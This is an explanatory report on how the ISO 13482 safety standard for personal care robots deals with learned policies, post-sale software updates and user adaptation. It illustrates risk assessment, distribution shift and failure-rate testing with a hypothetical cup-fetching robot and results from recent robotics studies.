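# Can Safety Standards for Personal Care Robots Accommodate Learned and Adaptive Behaviour?

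## What does ISO 13482 ask for, and what is a learning robot?

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots, machines that help people in daily life outside industry and medicine. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in February 2014. Until then, the only international standard on robot safety was ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots. Unlike industrial robots, personal care robots usually move among people with no physical guards between them, and their tasks often involve touching a person.

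Some recent home robots move and grasp using behaviour learned from data, and their makers keep changing that behaviour over the network after the sale. A manufacturer who follows ISO 13482 gathers safety evidence about a particular design, so it matters what kind of learning a robot does and when.

### Which robots the standard covers

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) defines a personal care robot as a service robot whose actions contribute directly to people's quality of life, excluding medical uses. It names three types. A mobile servant robot moves around to perform serving tasks, such as handling objects or giving information. A physical assistant robot adds to a person's abilities; it may be a wearable exoskeleton or a powered walking aid that the user can grip and release. A person carrier robot takes people to a destination.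 The standard does not cover toys, flying or water-borne robots, anything that travels faster than 20 km/h, industrial or military robots, or robots that count as medical devices.

A robot's category depends more on its purpose than on its hardware. In a guide to applying the standard, ISO (2019) classes an exoskeleton as a physical assistant robot when a healthy person uses it outside industry, and as a medical robot when a patient with an impaired limb uses it. A machine that serves food and also dispenses medicine to a patient falls into two categories, and its maker should consider both sets of standards. The guide treats a robot vacuum cleaner as a household robot because it does housework.

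ISO last confirmed the 2014 edition in 2020 and lists it as current but to be revised. By June 2026 a second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final draft stage. An earlier draft, which ISO circulated for voting in 2024, widens the scope to service robots in personal and professional use, removes the clauses on person carriers and adds one on cyber security. It also has annexes that relate its requirements to European machinery law.

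### The cup robot

A personal care robot might be a wheeled machine with one arm that fetches a cup from the kitchen and hands it to an older person with poor balance. The first example in ISO's guide is almost the same machine. The guide's robot is about 1.5 m high, weighs 150 kg, and has a four-wheeled base, a three-fingered gripper that lifts up to 2 kg, and a top speed of 1 m/s. Once given a command, it moves between rooms, avoids obstacles, and finds, grasps and delivers objects without human help. ISO puts it in the high-risk group of mobile servant robots because it has an arm and is neither small nor light.

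The guide's robot supports elderly people in general. Poor balance is an extra assumption, and it changes the risks. A nudge that a steady adult would hardly notice can make someone with poor balance fall, and so can reaching for a cup that the robot delivers a little too far away.

### How the method works

The method comes from ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machinery. It starts by setting the robot's limits, which cover who will use it, where, and for what. In ISO's example, the floor is flat, without steps, and slopes stay below 5 degrees. The robot handles no knives and nothing very hot, so the cup robot may bring water but not freshly boiled tea. Each of these limits removes hazards before anyone has to deal with them.

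The standard next requires manufacturers to identify the hazards, or potential sources of harm, of each design. An annex provides a checklist of typical hazards, with a warning that it is not complete. Manufacturers must give particular attention to, among other things, wrong decisions by the robot, differences in users' knowledge and physical condition, sudden movements by people or pets, and uncertainty about the objects that a servant robot handles. For the cup robot, the hazards would include the arm striking the person, the base rolling over a foot, and the gripper letting go too early and wetting the floor.

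Then the manufacturer estimates the risk of each hazard, which combines how severe the harm would be with how probable it is. In the example method in ISO's guide, the manufacturer judges whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether the person is exposed seldom or often, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether the person could notice it and get out of the way. These judgements give a risk index from 1 to 6, where 1 and 2 are low and 5 and 6 are high. The risk of the cup robot bumping into its user gets a higher index because the injury may be a broken hip, the two share a home all day, and someone unsteady cannot jump aside.

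The manufacturer judges which index is still acceptable, normally giving a justification. According to the 2014 text, no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits in collisions existed when it was published. Manufacturers who rely on numbers must validate their measuring method or show that figures from other sources suit the case.

If a risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it in a fixed order. The first step is inherently safe design, which for the cup robot means a lighter arm, rounded edges and weaker motors. If design cannot remove enough of the risk, the manufacturer adds protective measures, such as a sensor that makes the robot slow down near people. The last step is information for the user, such as a line in the manual about keeping the robot away from stairs. The manufacturer may not use a warning in the manual in place of a sensor that would have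 worked. After each round, the manufacturer assesses the remaining risk again and repeats the process until that risk is acceptable.

### Safety functions and the evidence for them

Many protective measures are safety functions, meaning functions meant to reach or keep a safe state with respect to a specific hazard. The cup robot performs a safety function when it detects a leg close ahead and slows down, whereas finding the cup is an ordinary function. The 2014 text lists changes of trajectory, reduced speed, limited force and the protective stop as examples of safety functions.

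A safe state is a condition in which the robot does not present an impending hazard, such as when the cup robot is parked in a corner of the living room with its arm folded. A protective stop interrupts operation and brings motion to an orderly halt to protect someone. If a grandchild runs in front of the robot, for example, the wheels brake and the arm keeps hold of the cup. Stopping is only one way to reach a safe state. ISO notes in its guide that a robot working this close to people gains flexibility if it adjusts its speed to the distance and relative speed of whatever is near it.

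A safety function that stops a 150 kg robot short of a person's legs must be more reliable than one that keeps its arm from knocking over a lamp. ISO 13849-1, another machinery standard, grades the required reliability by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). ISO 13482 recommends levels for typical functions of typical robots as a guideline, but the manufacturer must still determine the required level from the risks of the actual robot. If that level is lower than the recommended one, the manufacturer needs substantial reasons and should document them for later review.

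Verification is objective evidence that the robot meets its specified requirements. If the specification gives the cup robot 30 cm to brake from full speed, an engineer can verify that with a tape measure. Validation is objective evidence that the robot meets the requirements of its intended use, such as trials showing that older people can take the cup without losing their balance. A robot may pass verification by braking within 30 cm every time, yet fail validation because an unsteady person who lurches forward needs it to keep a greater distance. Revalidation means repeating some or all of the validation after the robot has changed.

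### Programmed and learned control

In a programmed robot, an engineer writes the rules that turn sensor readings into movements. To pick up a cup, the program might find the handle in the camera image, move the gripper to a point 10 cm in front of it, advance, and close the fingers until a sensor reads 5 newtons. Somebody chose each of those numbers, so a reviewer can find them, ask why the grip force is 5 newtons and not 8, and test higher and lower values.

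A learned policy is also a mapping from sensor readings to robot actions, but its parameters come from training on data. It is typically a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the output resembles recorded demonstrations or scores well on a measure of success. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations across robots, simulated interaction and feedback from real operation as sources of training data. It also describes vision–language–action models, which connect what a robot sees and a spoken or written instruction to the actions it takes. In a learned policy, the grip force depends on parameters throughout the network, and no single parameter represents 5 newtons.

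Most robots combine learned and programmed software. A learned policy may choose the movement while a programmed controller drives the motors and a third, perhaps quite simple, program monitors the distance to people. The word "learning" is also ambiguous, because a robot can respond to events without learning anything. Gao and colleagues distinguish execution from training. If the gripper closes and misses the cup, new camera images update the robot's estimate of where the cup is, and it tries again from another angle. The robot has changed its next action without changing its parameters.

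### Frozen, updated, adapting

The value of safety evidence depends on whether the robot in the home is still the one the manufacturer tested. Learning can affect this in different ways, which need separate treatment.

A frozen policy is a learned policy that the manufacturer trains and tests before delivery, and whose parameters do not change afterwards. The cup robot may still do things that nobody saw in testing, since no test covers every kitchen, but it will process the same input with the same parameters in its tenth year as in its first week.

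An update is a new software or model version that the manufacturer installs on robots already in use, usually over a network. The cup robot that handed over cups well on Monday may reach differently on Tuesday, and so may every other robot of its model. With an update, someone decides to make the change at a known time and can test it first. Gao and colleagues say that newly trained parameters require validation before release. They add that releasing a policy does not by itself activate it on a robot, so different homes can run different versions at the same time.

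User adaptation is a change in a robot's settings or learned parameters, made during use, to suit one person or home. The cup robot might learn that its user takes the cup with the left hand and grips slowly, then start approaching from the left and waiting longer before letting go. No engineer at the manufacturer sees that change before it takes effect, and each home ends up with a slightly different robot. Adaptation does not require new parameters. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot's memory can keep records or skills for later use while the model stays the same. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully say that the policy is frozen even though the robot's behaviour towards its user has changed.

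One product can combine all of this, with a frozen policy between updates and some adaptation on top.

### What already exists in homes

Robots of this kind are on the market in small numbers. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), an International Federation of Robotics release published on LiveNews.co.nz, reports that sales of consumer service robots rose 37% in 2025. About 7,000 full-size humanoid robots were sold that year for commercial and professional use. Most humanoid applications were still specialised and often needed a person to operate the robot remotely.

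The best-documented home robot is NEO, a humanoid of about 30 kg from the company 1X, priced at $20,000 or $499 a month. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), promised that it would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. Fetching things for people is what a mobile servant robot does under ISO 13482, though folding laundry looks more like housework. In July 2026, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected NEO to be in American homes at the end of the year, with remote operators controlling it at first. That same month, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged its touch-sensitive hands impressive but said it still lacked the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores.

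NEO's movements come from a learned policy. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) describes a vision–language–action model, trained on both failures and successes, that can pick up objects it has never seen. According to The Robot Report, the model runs entirely on the robot's own processor. NEO could therefore operate with a frozen policy between software versions, though 1X does not use that term.

Updates are central to how 1X sells NEO. Jang and colleagues wrote that the robot "grows in abilities with every software update", and in January 2026 1X (2026) announced an update that draws on internet video to turn new requests into actions, a much bigger change than a bug fix. But customers were still waiting for their robots then, so the announcement is weak evidence of updates to robots in use. Isaac 0, a laundry-folding robot from Weave Robotics that sells for roughly $8,000, is better evidence because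 it was already shipping to homes in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2026. Jungco (2026) reported in *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* that it improves through weekly AI updates and that remote specialists correct its mistakes. Isaac 0 handles clothes rather than people, but its successor, Isaac 1, has a motorised base for moving around the home, and New Atlas reported that it can clear clutter and make beds.

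There is less evidence for user adaptation. Jang and colleagues wrote that NEO would "learn and develop new skills" with continued use, and that its memory would let it recall past conversations and adapt its responses. The memory is user adaptation, but they described it for conversation, reminders and grocery lists. They did not explain whether each household's robot would learn the new skills itself, or whether 1X would use the collected experience to train a new model and send it to every robot, which would be an update. Neither 1X nor Weave has described a robot that changes how it moves around a particular person, as the cup robot would if it learned to let go of the cup later.

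## Does ISO 13482 really assume fixed behaviour?

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 does not explicitly require a robot's behaviour to stay fixed. Its scope, definitions and rules on risk assessment do not mention machine learning, software updates or user adaptation. However, several of the rules work only if the robot in the home is still much like the one the manufacturer tested.

"Fixed behaviour" can mean that a robot repeats one movement, like a welding arm in a car factory, or that its movements vary but its way of choosing them stays the same. With a frozen policy, the cup robot takes a new path around every misplaced chair, but its mapping from sensor readings to actions does not change. An update or user adaptation can change that mapping.

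ISO sells the standard, and the free preview of the 2014 edition ends with clause 4.3. Only the titles of the later clauses are public, including clause 5.12 on incorrect autonomous decisions and actions, clause 5.16 on localisation and navigation errors, and clause 7 on verification and validation. The titles do not specify what a manufacturer has to do.

### Where the standard leaves room for learning

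ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". This definition doesn't specify how the robot gets from sensing to action, so it covers both a program written by an engineer and a learned policy.

Clause 4.2, which lists matters that need particular attention, is better evidence. The list includes both the "uncertainty of autonomous decisions made by the robot" and the harm that wrong decisions could do. If a manufacturer could list in advance everything the robot would ever do, there would be little uncertainty to consider. The same clause covers robot movements that are normal but unexpected. For example, the cup robot might swing its arm around from the left because that worked well in training, which would be normal for the robot but unexpected for the person holding out a hand on the right.

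None of this shows that ISO had learning in mind, because a programmed robot also makes uncertain decisions, for example when its camera mistakes a glass door for an open doorway. The introduction to the 2014 edition does not include learning among the additions it suggests for future editions, which are more specific requirements for particular types of robot and fuller numerical data for groups such as children, elderly people and pregnant women.

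The titles of clauses 5.12 and 5.16 show that ISO treats bad decisions and navigation errors as separate hazards, like batteries and sharp edges. BSI, Britain's national standards body, confirms this in a consumer brochure that advises manufacturers to include both in their risk assessment. Engineers can also test for these hazards. According to BSI's *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482 — Safety-related test methods*, the companion report ISO/TR 23482-1 describes tests for the "reliability of autonomous decisions and actions", as well as tests of endurance and static stability. These tests are guidelines, and manufacturers choose among them based on the robot's design and use.

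Manufacturers also have some freedom in how they assess risk. Clause 4.3 requires them to design suitable risk estimation methods case by case. The maker of a learned policy could run the cup robot through ten thousand simulated handovers and count how often it lets go too early, as long as the maker can defend the simulation as a way to measure early release. If a robot lacks the protective measures that the standard specifies, the maker is to use a risk assessment, under the standard's introduction, to work out what the robot needs instead. An unusual control method therefore does not in itself put a robot outside the standard.

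### Where the evidence belongs to one design

ISO 13482 requires the manufacturer to carry out hazard identification "for each design". BSI's brochure paraphrases this as each different robot model, and the 2014 edition's own definitions do not include "design". If a new version of the robot's policy counts as a new design, the manufacturer must repeat hazard identification for every version, but if "design" means only the hardware and its general purpose, the manufacturer could replace the whole policy without repeating it.

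The wording fits both readings. The stricter reading seems more sensible when an update gives the robot new abilities, because the earlier list of hazards may not cover them. If a cup robot learns to carry soup, it can scald someone, even though its arm and wheels haven't changed. But this is an inference from the clause's purpose, and a manufacturer could dispute it.

Clause 4.3 of ISO 13482 requires manufacturers to evaluate the risk that remains once all design and protective measures are in place, and to prove that it is acceptable. This order suggests that the design is finished before the proof begins. The standard does not say that the robot must then stay the same, and the clause gives no instructions for a robot that changes later. The presumption of stability comes from the requirement for proof, because evidence that the cup robot is acceptably safe on Monday applies on Tuesday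 only if nothing that affects the risk has changed overnight.

Changing a programmed robot after testing can also put its safety evidence out of date. If an engineer edits one line to raise the grip force from 5 newtons to 8, the old evidence about crushed fingers no longer applies. So clause 4.3 has a problem with change after testing, whatever the source of the change. A frozen policy does not raise this problem, because it stays the same after testing.

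The definitions of verification and validation support the same reading. Both refer to objective evidence that requirements "have been fulfilled", which describes a robot that somebody has already examined. Any requirement for the manufacturer to gather that evidence again after a change would belong in clause 7. That clause takes up less than a page of the 2014 edition, so it can hardly contain a detailed procedure for changed robots, though other clauses may have relevant rules.

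The companion report on test methods also gives guidance on selecting test samples. Testing a sample is useful if the tested robots resemble the ones people buy. With a frozen policy, the software meets this condition easily because every robot gets an identical copy, but the condition is harder to meet once robots have spent a year adapting to different people.

The scope of ISO 13482 excludes robots manufactured before the standard's publication date, and the 2024 draft of the second edition has the same rule. Taken literally, the new edition would never cover a robot built the month before it comes out, even if the manufacturer replaced the robot's entire policy two years later. ISO probably meant only to spare manufacturers from rebuilding old machines, but the rule still depends on when the robot was built and takes no account of later software changes.

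### Who changes the robot?

ISO defines the operator as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot and to make "parameter and program changes". Giving someone the job of changing the program implies that it can change, which is the clearest evidence against the premise that the standard assumes fixed behaviour.

But the definition also treats change as something a person does deliberately. An update fits this fairly well, because an engineer at the manufacturer decides to release it. The engineer could count as an operator for that purpose, though they do not start or stop the robot in anyone's living room. User adaptation fits badly, because nobody has decided to change a parameter if the cup robot starts waiting longer before it lets go in response to its user's slow grip. ISO notes that the operator and the person who benefits from the robot can be the same, so the older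 person might be the operator, but taking a cup slowly is not making a program change in any ordinary sense.

The definition of operator in the 2014 edition does not establish that the standard bans robots that change themselves. ISO marks requirements with the word "shall", which does not appear in this definition because it only sets out what a term means. We can infer at most that the drafters were thinking of changes made by people.

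ISO 13482 does treat safety work as continuing after the sale. Its introduction offers guidance on the use of robots "during their full life cycle" and notes that the risks depend partly on how a robot is programmed and maintained, though this is background and not a requirement. The manufacturer and the supplier must meet the safety requirements, so it is at least clear who would be responsible for a robot whose behaviour became less safe.

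The 2014 edition allows for behaviour that varies and for people who reprogram the robot, but its clauses up to 4.3 provide no procedure for keeping the evidence current when the robot changes. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. That finding is consistent with this reading, but it concerns a whole field and is weak evidence about any one clause.

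### Has ISO published the second edition?

The second edition of ISO 13482 was probably still unpublished in December 2026, but the latest evidence is from August. ISO marked the 2014 edition for revision in July 2021, and national bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final text for formal approval on 24 July 2025. Almost a year later, in June 2026, ISO still listed it at that stage, and *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the project page of Germany's national standards body, DIN, still listed it as a planned document.

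In August 2026, however, the testing and certification company Intertek was already using the name EN ISO 13482:2026 (EN indicates a European standard) on a page advertising its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. Intertek may have used the name before the new edition was published. In April, a catalogue entry for the European version of ISO's draft had shown a publication date of 22 March 2026 but the status "Not Published", so 2026 was evidently the planned year. In August, the Serbian standards institute's catalogue still listed the 2014 edition as published and due for revision. Unless ISO has released the new edition since then, manufacturers have to work with the old one.

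### What the second edition adds

The free preview of the 2024 draft includes the foreword, introduction, scope, list of required references and the first thirteen definitions. The wording of the safety requirements is not public, and the final text may differ from the draft.

In the foreword, ISO lists the main changes, including the removal of person carriers, a new clause on cyber security, rules for robots that use lifts, and fuller coverage of wearable robots. Machine learning, updates and adaptation do not appear in the list, the introduction or the scope.

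ISO lists the definitions in alphabetical order, so even part of the list shows whether some terms are missing. The entries examined here run from "allowed contact" to "manual control device" and do not include "artificial intelligence", "learning" or "machine learning". "Adaptation" would come before the first entry, so it is missing too. "Software update" would come later, so the draft might still define it. ISO 13482 also borrows definitions from ISO 12100 and from ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary, which could define terms missing from its own list.

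The standard's required references support a similar conclusion. They cover subjects from hydraulic systems to salt spray tests, but not machine learning, which ISO covers in separate technical reports, ISO/TR 22100-5 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. The absence of these reports from the list is weak evidence, since technical reports contain information rather than requirements and would not normally be included.

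Clause 4.12 of the draft is the most likely to affect learned behaviour. It is titled "Autonomous decisions and actions", whereas the corresponding 2014 clause was titled "Hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". After a general part, its subclauses follow the usual three steps of risk reduction. For the cup robot, these could mean excluding hot drinks from the tasks it may choose, making it stop when it cannot reliably locate the person's hand, and explaining in the manual which objects it confuses.

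The last subclause, 4.12.5, covers verification and validation. Its place in the clause suggests that it presumably requires evidence about the robot's decisions, not only about its brakes or battery. That would suit a learned policy, because training produces its decisions. The 2014 edition may already have had an equivalent, though, since its contents list does not show the subclauses of clause 5.12. The subclause must also be short, because the whole of clause 4.12 fits on two pages, compared with about eight for the clause on robot motion. That is enough space to require manufacturers to test decisions, but hardly enough to set out a method for judging training data or comparing successive versions of a policy.

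Rules about updates could be elsewhere in the draft, perhaps in clause 6.14.5, on a maintenance mode, or clause 8.4, on the service manual. The cyber security clause includes measures for "managing access privilege and stability of operation", which may limit who can install an update. This would help against a stranger who tampers with the cup robot, but it would not show that the robot still holds the cup properly under the manufacturer's own new policy.

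The draft is stricter about safety functions. Section 6.1 and a normative annex of about seventeen pages set performance requirements for these functions, whereas the 2014 edition gave its recommended performance levels as a guideline. ISO seems to have put more work into the functions that stop or slow a robot than into how the robot decides what to do.

The draft's scope rule could also matter for robots that gain abilities over time. It excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards, but includes robots with several intended uses if one of those uses is within the scope. A robot sold for vacuuming might therefore come under ISO 13482 after an update that lets it fetch things. ISO does not specify whether a use that the manufacturer adds after the sale would count.

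Intertek's webinar page lists "software and AI influences on safety" as a topic, so the final text could include something on AI that the 2024 preview lacks. But the webinar also covers the EU's machinery regulation and UL 3300, a North American standard, and the topic may have come from one of those.

### A common standard for all robots

ISO is also drafting ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which covers safety requirements common to service and industrial robots. In April 2026 it was a working draft, well behind the second edition of ISO 13482. The draft's scope does not mention learning and excludes service robots that fall under ISO 13482, so any rules on learning added to it would not apply directly to the cup robot.

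## What breaks when behaviour is learned from data and then frozen?

A frozen policy is the easiest kind of learned behaviour for ISO 13482 to accommodate, because the robot in the home runs the same software that the manufacturer tested. Gathering the safety evidence before release is still difficult, because nobody wrote down how the policy should behave, reviewers cannot trace its decisions through the code, and it may fail with lighting, clutter or people that the training data did not include.

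### No written specification

The specification for a robot programmed to hand someone a cup might state that the gripper opens only when the person pulls on the cup with at least 2 newtons. During verification, an engineer can trace that requirement to a line of code and test it. If the robot uses a learned policy instead, the manufacturer might record 5,000 handovers and train a network to imitate them. The people in the recordings pull with different amounts of force, and no document specifies when the gripper should open.

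ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), explains that in a learned system, the choice of training data and the measure of error that training reduces take the place of a formal specification. The requirements are implicit in the examples, so engineers cannot trace a given aspect of the robot's behaviour to a specific written statement.

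An unwritten requirement can easily be wrong. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of robot arms to sort waste next to a person, using recordings of operators controlling the arms remotely. In an early version, the operators paused the arms when the person came close, and the trained policy often hit the person. The researchers then told the operators to pull the arms back instead, and the new policy learned to avoid the person. The operators' habits had served as the specification for a safety-relevant behaviour, and the researchers noticed the mistake only when they ran the robot.

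The manufacturer can still specify results, such as the 30 cm braking distance, and test for them regardless of what software drives the wheels. ISO and IEC also suggest linking each risk in the hazard analysis to the data, and checking that the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it. For a dropped cup, the variations might include wet cups, cups without handles and people who grab too early. This fits well with hazard identification under ISO 13482, but it relies on somebody thinking of the variations.

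Training also makes it harder to address hazards separately. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design the measures against different risks not to interfere with each other, and check each one separately. But training data added to reduce one risk can change how a learned policy handles another. If the manufacturer adds recordings of slow releases for people with a weak grip, the cup robot may also hold on too long when someone pulls firmly, and that person could lose their balance. The manufacturer would therefore have to retest the other hazards after each round of training, even before selling the first robot.

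### No code path to inspect

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases in a typical safety assessment of a robot. Assessors review the design documents or source code, then experiment on the robot itself. The review is much less informative for a learned policy, because the code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. A reviewer could find that code free of errors without learning when the gripper will open.

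Testers of conventional software also use its structure to decide what to test. If a program has one branch for cups with handles and another for cups without, they can make sure their tests run both. In a typical network, every image passes through the same layers, so one test can run all the code and reveal almost nothing about other cups. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes many existing test techniques as inefficient or even ineffective for such models.

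Freezing the policy makes failures easier to investigate. If the robot records its sensor readings, an engineer can rerun the same policy on them and see whether the error recurs. Many recent policies start from random noise when they generate a movement, so the robot may need to record that noise too. But reproducing one failure does not show which other sensor readings would cause the same error.

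### When the home differs from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. The model's parameters stay the same, but the evenings get darker, the family buys a new table, or a visitor arrives in a long coat.

In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) tested how changes in lighting affect learned navigation policies on a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot 4. They drove the robot along indoor routes to record images, then had the policies retrace the routes using those images. A run failed if the robot hit something or got lost. ViNT, a policy trained on real driving data, completed 11 of 12 runs in open space but none of the 12 in which the lighting had changed since the recording. The researchers' own policy, FAINT, completed 11 of 12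 runs in open space and all 12 with changed lighting. They think FAINT copes better because it uses an image encoder already trained on varied visual tasks.

The decline can be steep. In *E-VLA* (2026), a robot arm with an ordinary camera scored 100% at picking up and placing objects at 75 lux, 35% at 30 lux and zero at 25 lux. Suomela and colleagues used 220 lux as regular indoor lighting and 25 lux as dim. A manufacturer could include a minimum brightness in the robot's limits of use, as ISO's example includes a maximum slope. That works if somebody has identified the condition and the robot can measure it.

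Excluding brown tables would be much harder. In *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on five tasks, including lifting a bag and passing a piece of cake from one arm to the other. They compared a standard policy with one trained on the same demonstrations, but with random shapes covering parts of many camera images. Each policy attempted each task 30 times in each condition, for a total of 1,500 trials.

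| Condition | Standard policy | Policy trained on partly covered images |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| Blue tabletop | 0.7% | 78.0% |
| Brown tabletop | 1.3% | 65.3% |
| Low light | 10.0% | 72.7% |
| Irrelevant objects nearby | 49.3% | 56.0% |

On the blue tabletop, the standard policy succeeded in one of 150 attempts. Better training recovered most of the loss, so this weakness is not inherent in frozen policies. But with irrelevant objects nearby, the retrained policy did slightly worse than the standard one on one task, succeeding in 17 of 30 attempts instead of 20. The researchers trained each policy only once, so another training run might give somewhat different figures.

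Unfamiliar people had a smaller effect in the study by Song and colleagues, which tested a policy on six tasks with 20 trials per task. The policy succeeded in 75.8% of trials with a familiar person in familiar clothes, 65.0% when that person wore colours absent from the training data, and 64.2% with two new people of different builds. Most failures were errors in handling objects. The robot still backed away from people about as well as before, but it misread pointing gestures more often when the person's build was unfamiliar.

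Evidence from care is also encouraging. In *Dressing in Motion* (2026), a robot arm with a learned policy helped seated people put an arm into a sleeve while they moved. It succeeded in 89% of 252 trials, most of them under distribution shift. How much a policy's performance drops depends on the training and on the kind of shift, and the manufacturer has to measure both.

A policy's published success rate may not apply to another robot either. The navigation policy NoMaD completed all 10 runs in *CARE* (2025), where the surroundings and setup were close to those of its training. On Suomela and colleagues' robot, it completed 1 of 12 runs in open space, perhaps because the camera and robot were different. A manufacturer who buys a frozen policy therefore needs to test it on its own hardware.

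### Failed tasks and dangerous failures

These experiments mostly measured whether the robot finished its task, not whether it was safe. If the cup robot cannot pick up a cup from a brown table, it fails its task but does not hurt its user. *NavWAM* (2026) tested three learned navigation models in the same 24 real episodes. One model, NWM, failed in 20 episodes and another, OmniVLA, in only 10, but each had seven failures in which the robot touched an obstacle or the operator stopped it for safety.

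Robots using learned navigation models can collide with obstacles even in office settings that should be familiar to the models. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on a tracked robot and a four-legged one. Three of the models failed to avoid collisions on a run of less than 4 m in an office corridor. On a longer office route, robots hit door frames, desks, chairs and pillars. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few examples of collisions and recoveries. They made only a few runs per model, too few to reliably estimate how often such collisions happen.

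### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose the cup robot runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, such as knocking its user over. A robot with a fairly high failure rate could also run that long without one by chance, so the manufacturer can't be certain that such failures are rare.

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this probability is 5%, because any higher rate would make a test without failures even less likely. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T.

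A thousand hours without a failure (about six weeks of non-stop running) gives an upper bound of 3 dangerous failures per 1,000 hours, so the true rate could still be as high as one every two weeks of continuous use. To show a rate below one per million hours, the manufacturer needs about three million failure-free hours, or 342 robot-years of continuous running. If each robot works for two hours a day, as a home robot might, this takes about 4,100 robot-years.

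A robot that meets the required failure rate could still fail this test. If it failed on average once every two million hours, half the permitted rate, it would have a 22% chance of completing three million hours without a failure. After a single failure, the manufacturer would need about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim.

One dangerous failure per million hours is a realistic target for some parts of a robot. ISO 13849-1 defines performance level d as a rate between that and one per ten million hours. This requirement applies to safety functions, such as the protective stop, and not to an ordinary task policy that only finds and carries cups. It would apply to the learned part if the manufacturer relied on that part for safety, for instance to detect people.

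Manufacturers normally calculate the failure rate for performance level d from component failure data, the circuit layout and the faults that the system can detect in itself, rather than by running robots for centuries. The calculation covers random hardware faults, and the standard addresses software errors through requirements on how engineers develop and test the software. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space habitats, reports that aviation guidance similarly combines failure probabilities of around one per billion flight-hours with qualitative assurance, without requiring a billion failure-free hours. With a learned policy, most of the danger comes from wrong outputs on working hardware, which component data cannot predict.

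The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose 1% of the three million test hours took place in dim light. Those 30,000 hours support a bound of only one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours in dim light. For someone who keeps the curtains closed all day, that is a hundred times weaker than the bound from the full test.

In a small real example from Song and colleagues, the policy backed away in all 92 cases in which one person's arm entered the robot's working area. If the cases were independent, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of about 3% on the chance of a collision in each case. When two people worked next to the robot, it hit someone in 2 of 46 cases, both times when the two people moved at once. The training data had never included two people. The task success rate was 65% with either one or two people, so it did not reflect the collisions.

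More trials of the same kind would not have solved this problem. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026), one simulated policy succeeded in 97.6% of 2,000 runs and in 97.4% of 10,000 new runs whose starting positions came from the same random generator. Another policy completed a chain of five tasks in 709 of 1,000 attempts, but in only 459 when the researchers drew the starting poses differently. A large test can therefore predict performance very well under similar conditions but poorly after a change in how starting poses are chosen.

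Simulation could supply the hours cheaply, but only if it predicts what happens in real homes. Suomela and colleagues report that two versions of FAINT, trained by different methods, had similar success rates in simulation but very different ones on the real robot. One succeeded on 87% of 2,500 simulated routes and in 23% of 30 real runs. The other scored 91% in simulation and 80% in reality.

### Is conventional software any better?

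A manufacturer could rightly reply that nobody proves conventional robot software correct either. The formula 3/T is the same for a programmed robot, whose software can also be too complex to understand and meets conditions its engineers did not expect. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026), an operator had to stop a walking robot in 2 of 66 trials because it was about to walk into glass. The robot ran Nav2, a widely used conventional navigation package, though the results do not show which part of the system was at fault.

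The reply is a good answer to anyone who demands a proof of correctness from learned policies but not from programmed ones. ISO 13482 requires acceptable risk, and a programmed robot with poor test results should not pass just because its code is readable.

But the same tests may not be enough for both. With programmed software, engineers can often prove something about part of the program and test the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates how much testing this saves. To show by testing alone that a program fails in at most one of a billion runs, engineers need about three billion runs without a failure. If they can prove that failures are impossible in all but a thousandth of the cases, weighted by how often each case occurs, they need only about three million failure-free runs on the remaining cases.

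For the cup robot, an engineer could prove that a few lines of code never pass on a speed command above 1 m/s, whatever the rest of the software does. It is much harder to prove that a learned policy never releases the cup before the person has hold of it, partly because the network is large. The proof would also need a precise definition of "has hold of it" in terms of camera images and forces, and the manufacturer trained the policy on examples because nobody had such a definition.

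## Can the learned part be kept outside the safety functions?

If conventional safety functions keep the cup robot from hurting anyone, whatever its learned policy does, the maker may not need to prove when the policy will let go of a cup or how often it will steer towards someone's legs. It then matters much less that nobody can inspect the policy.

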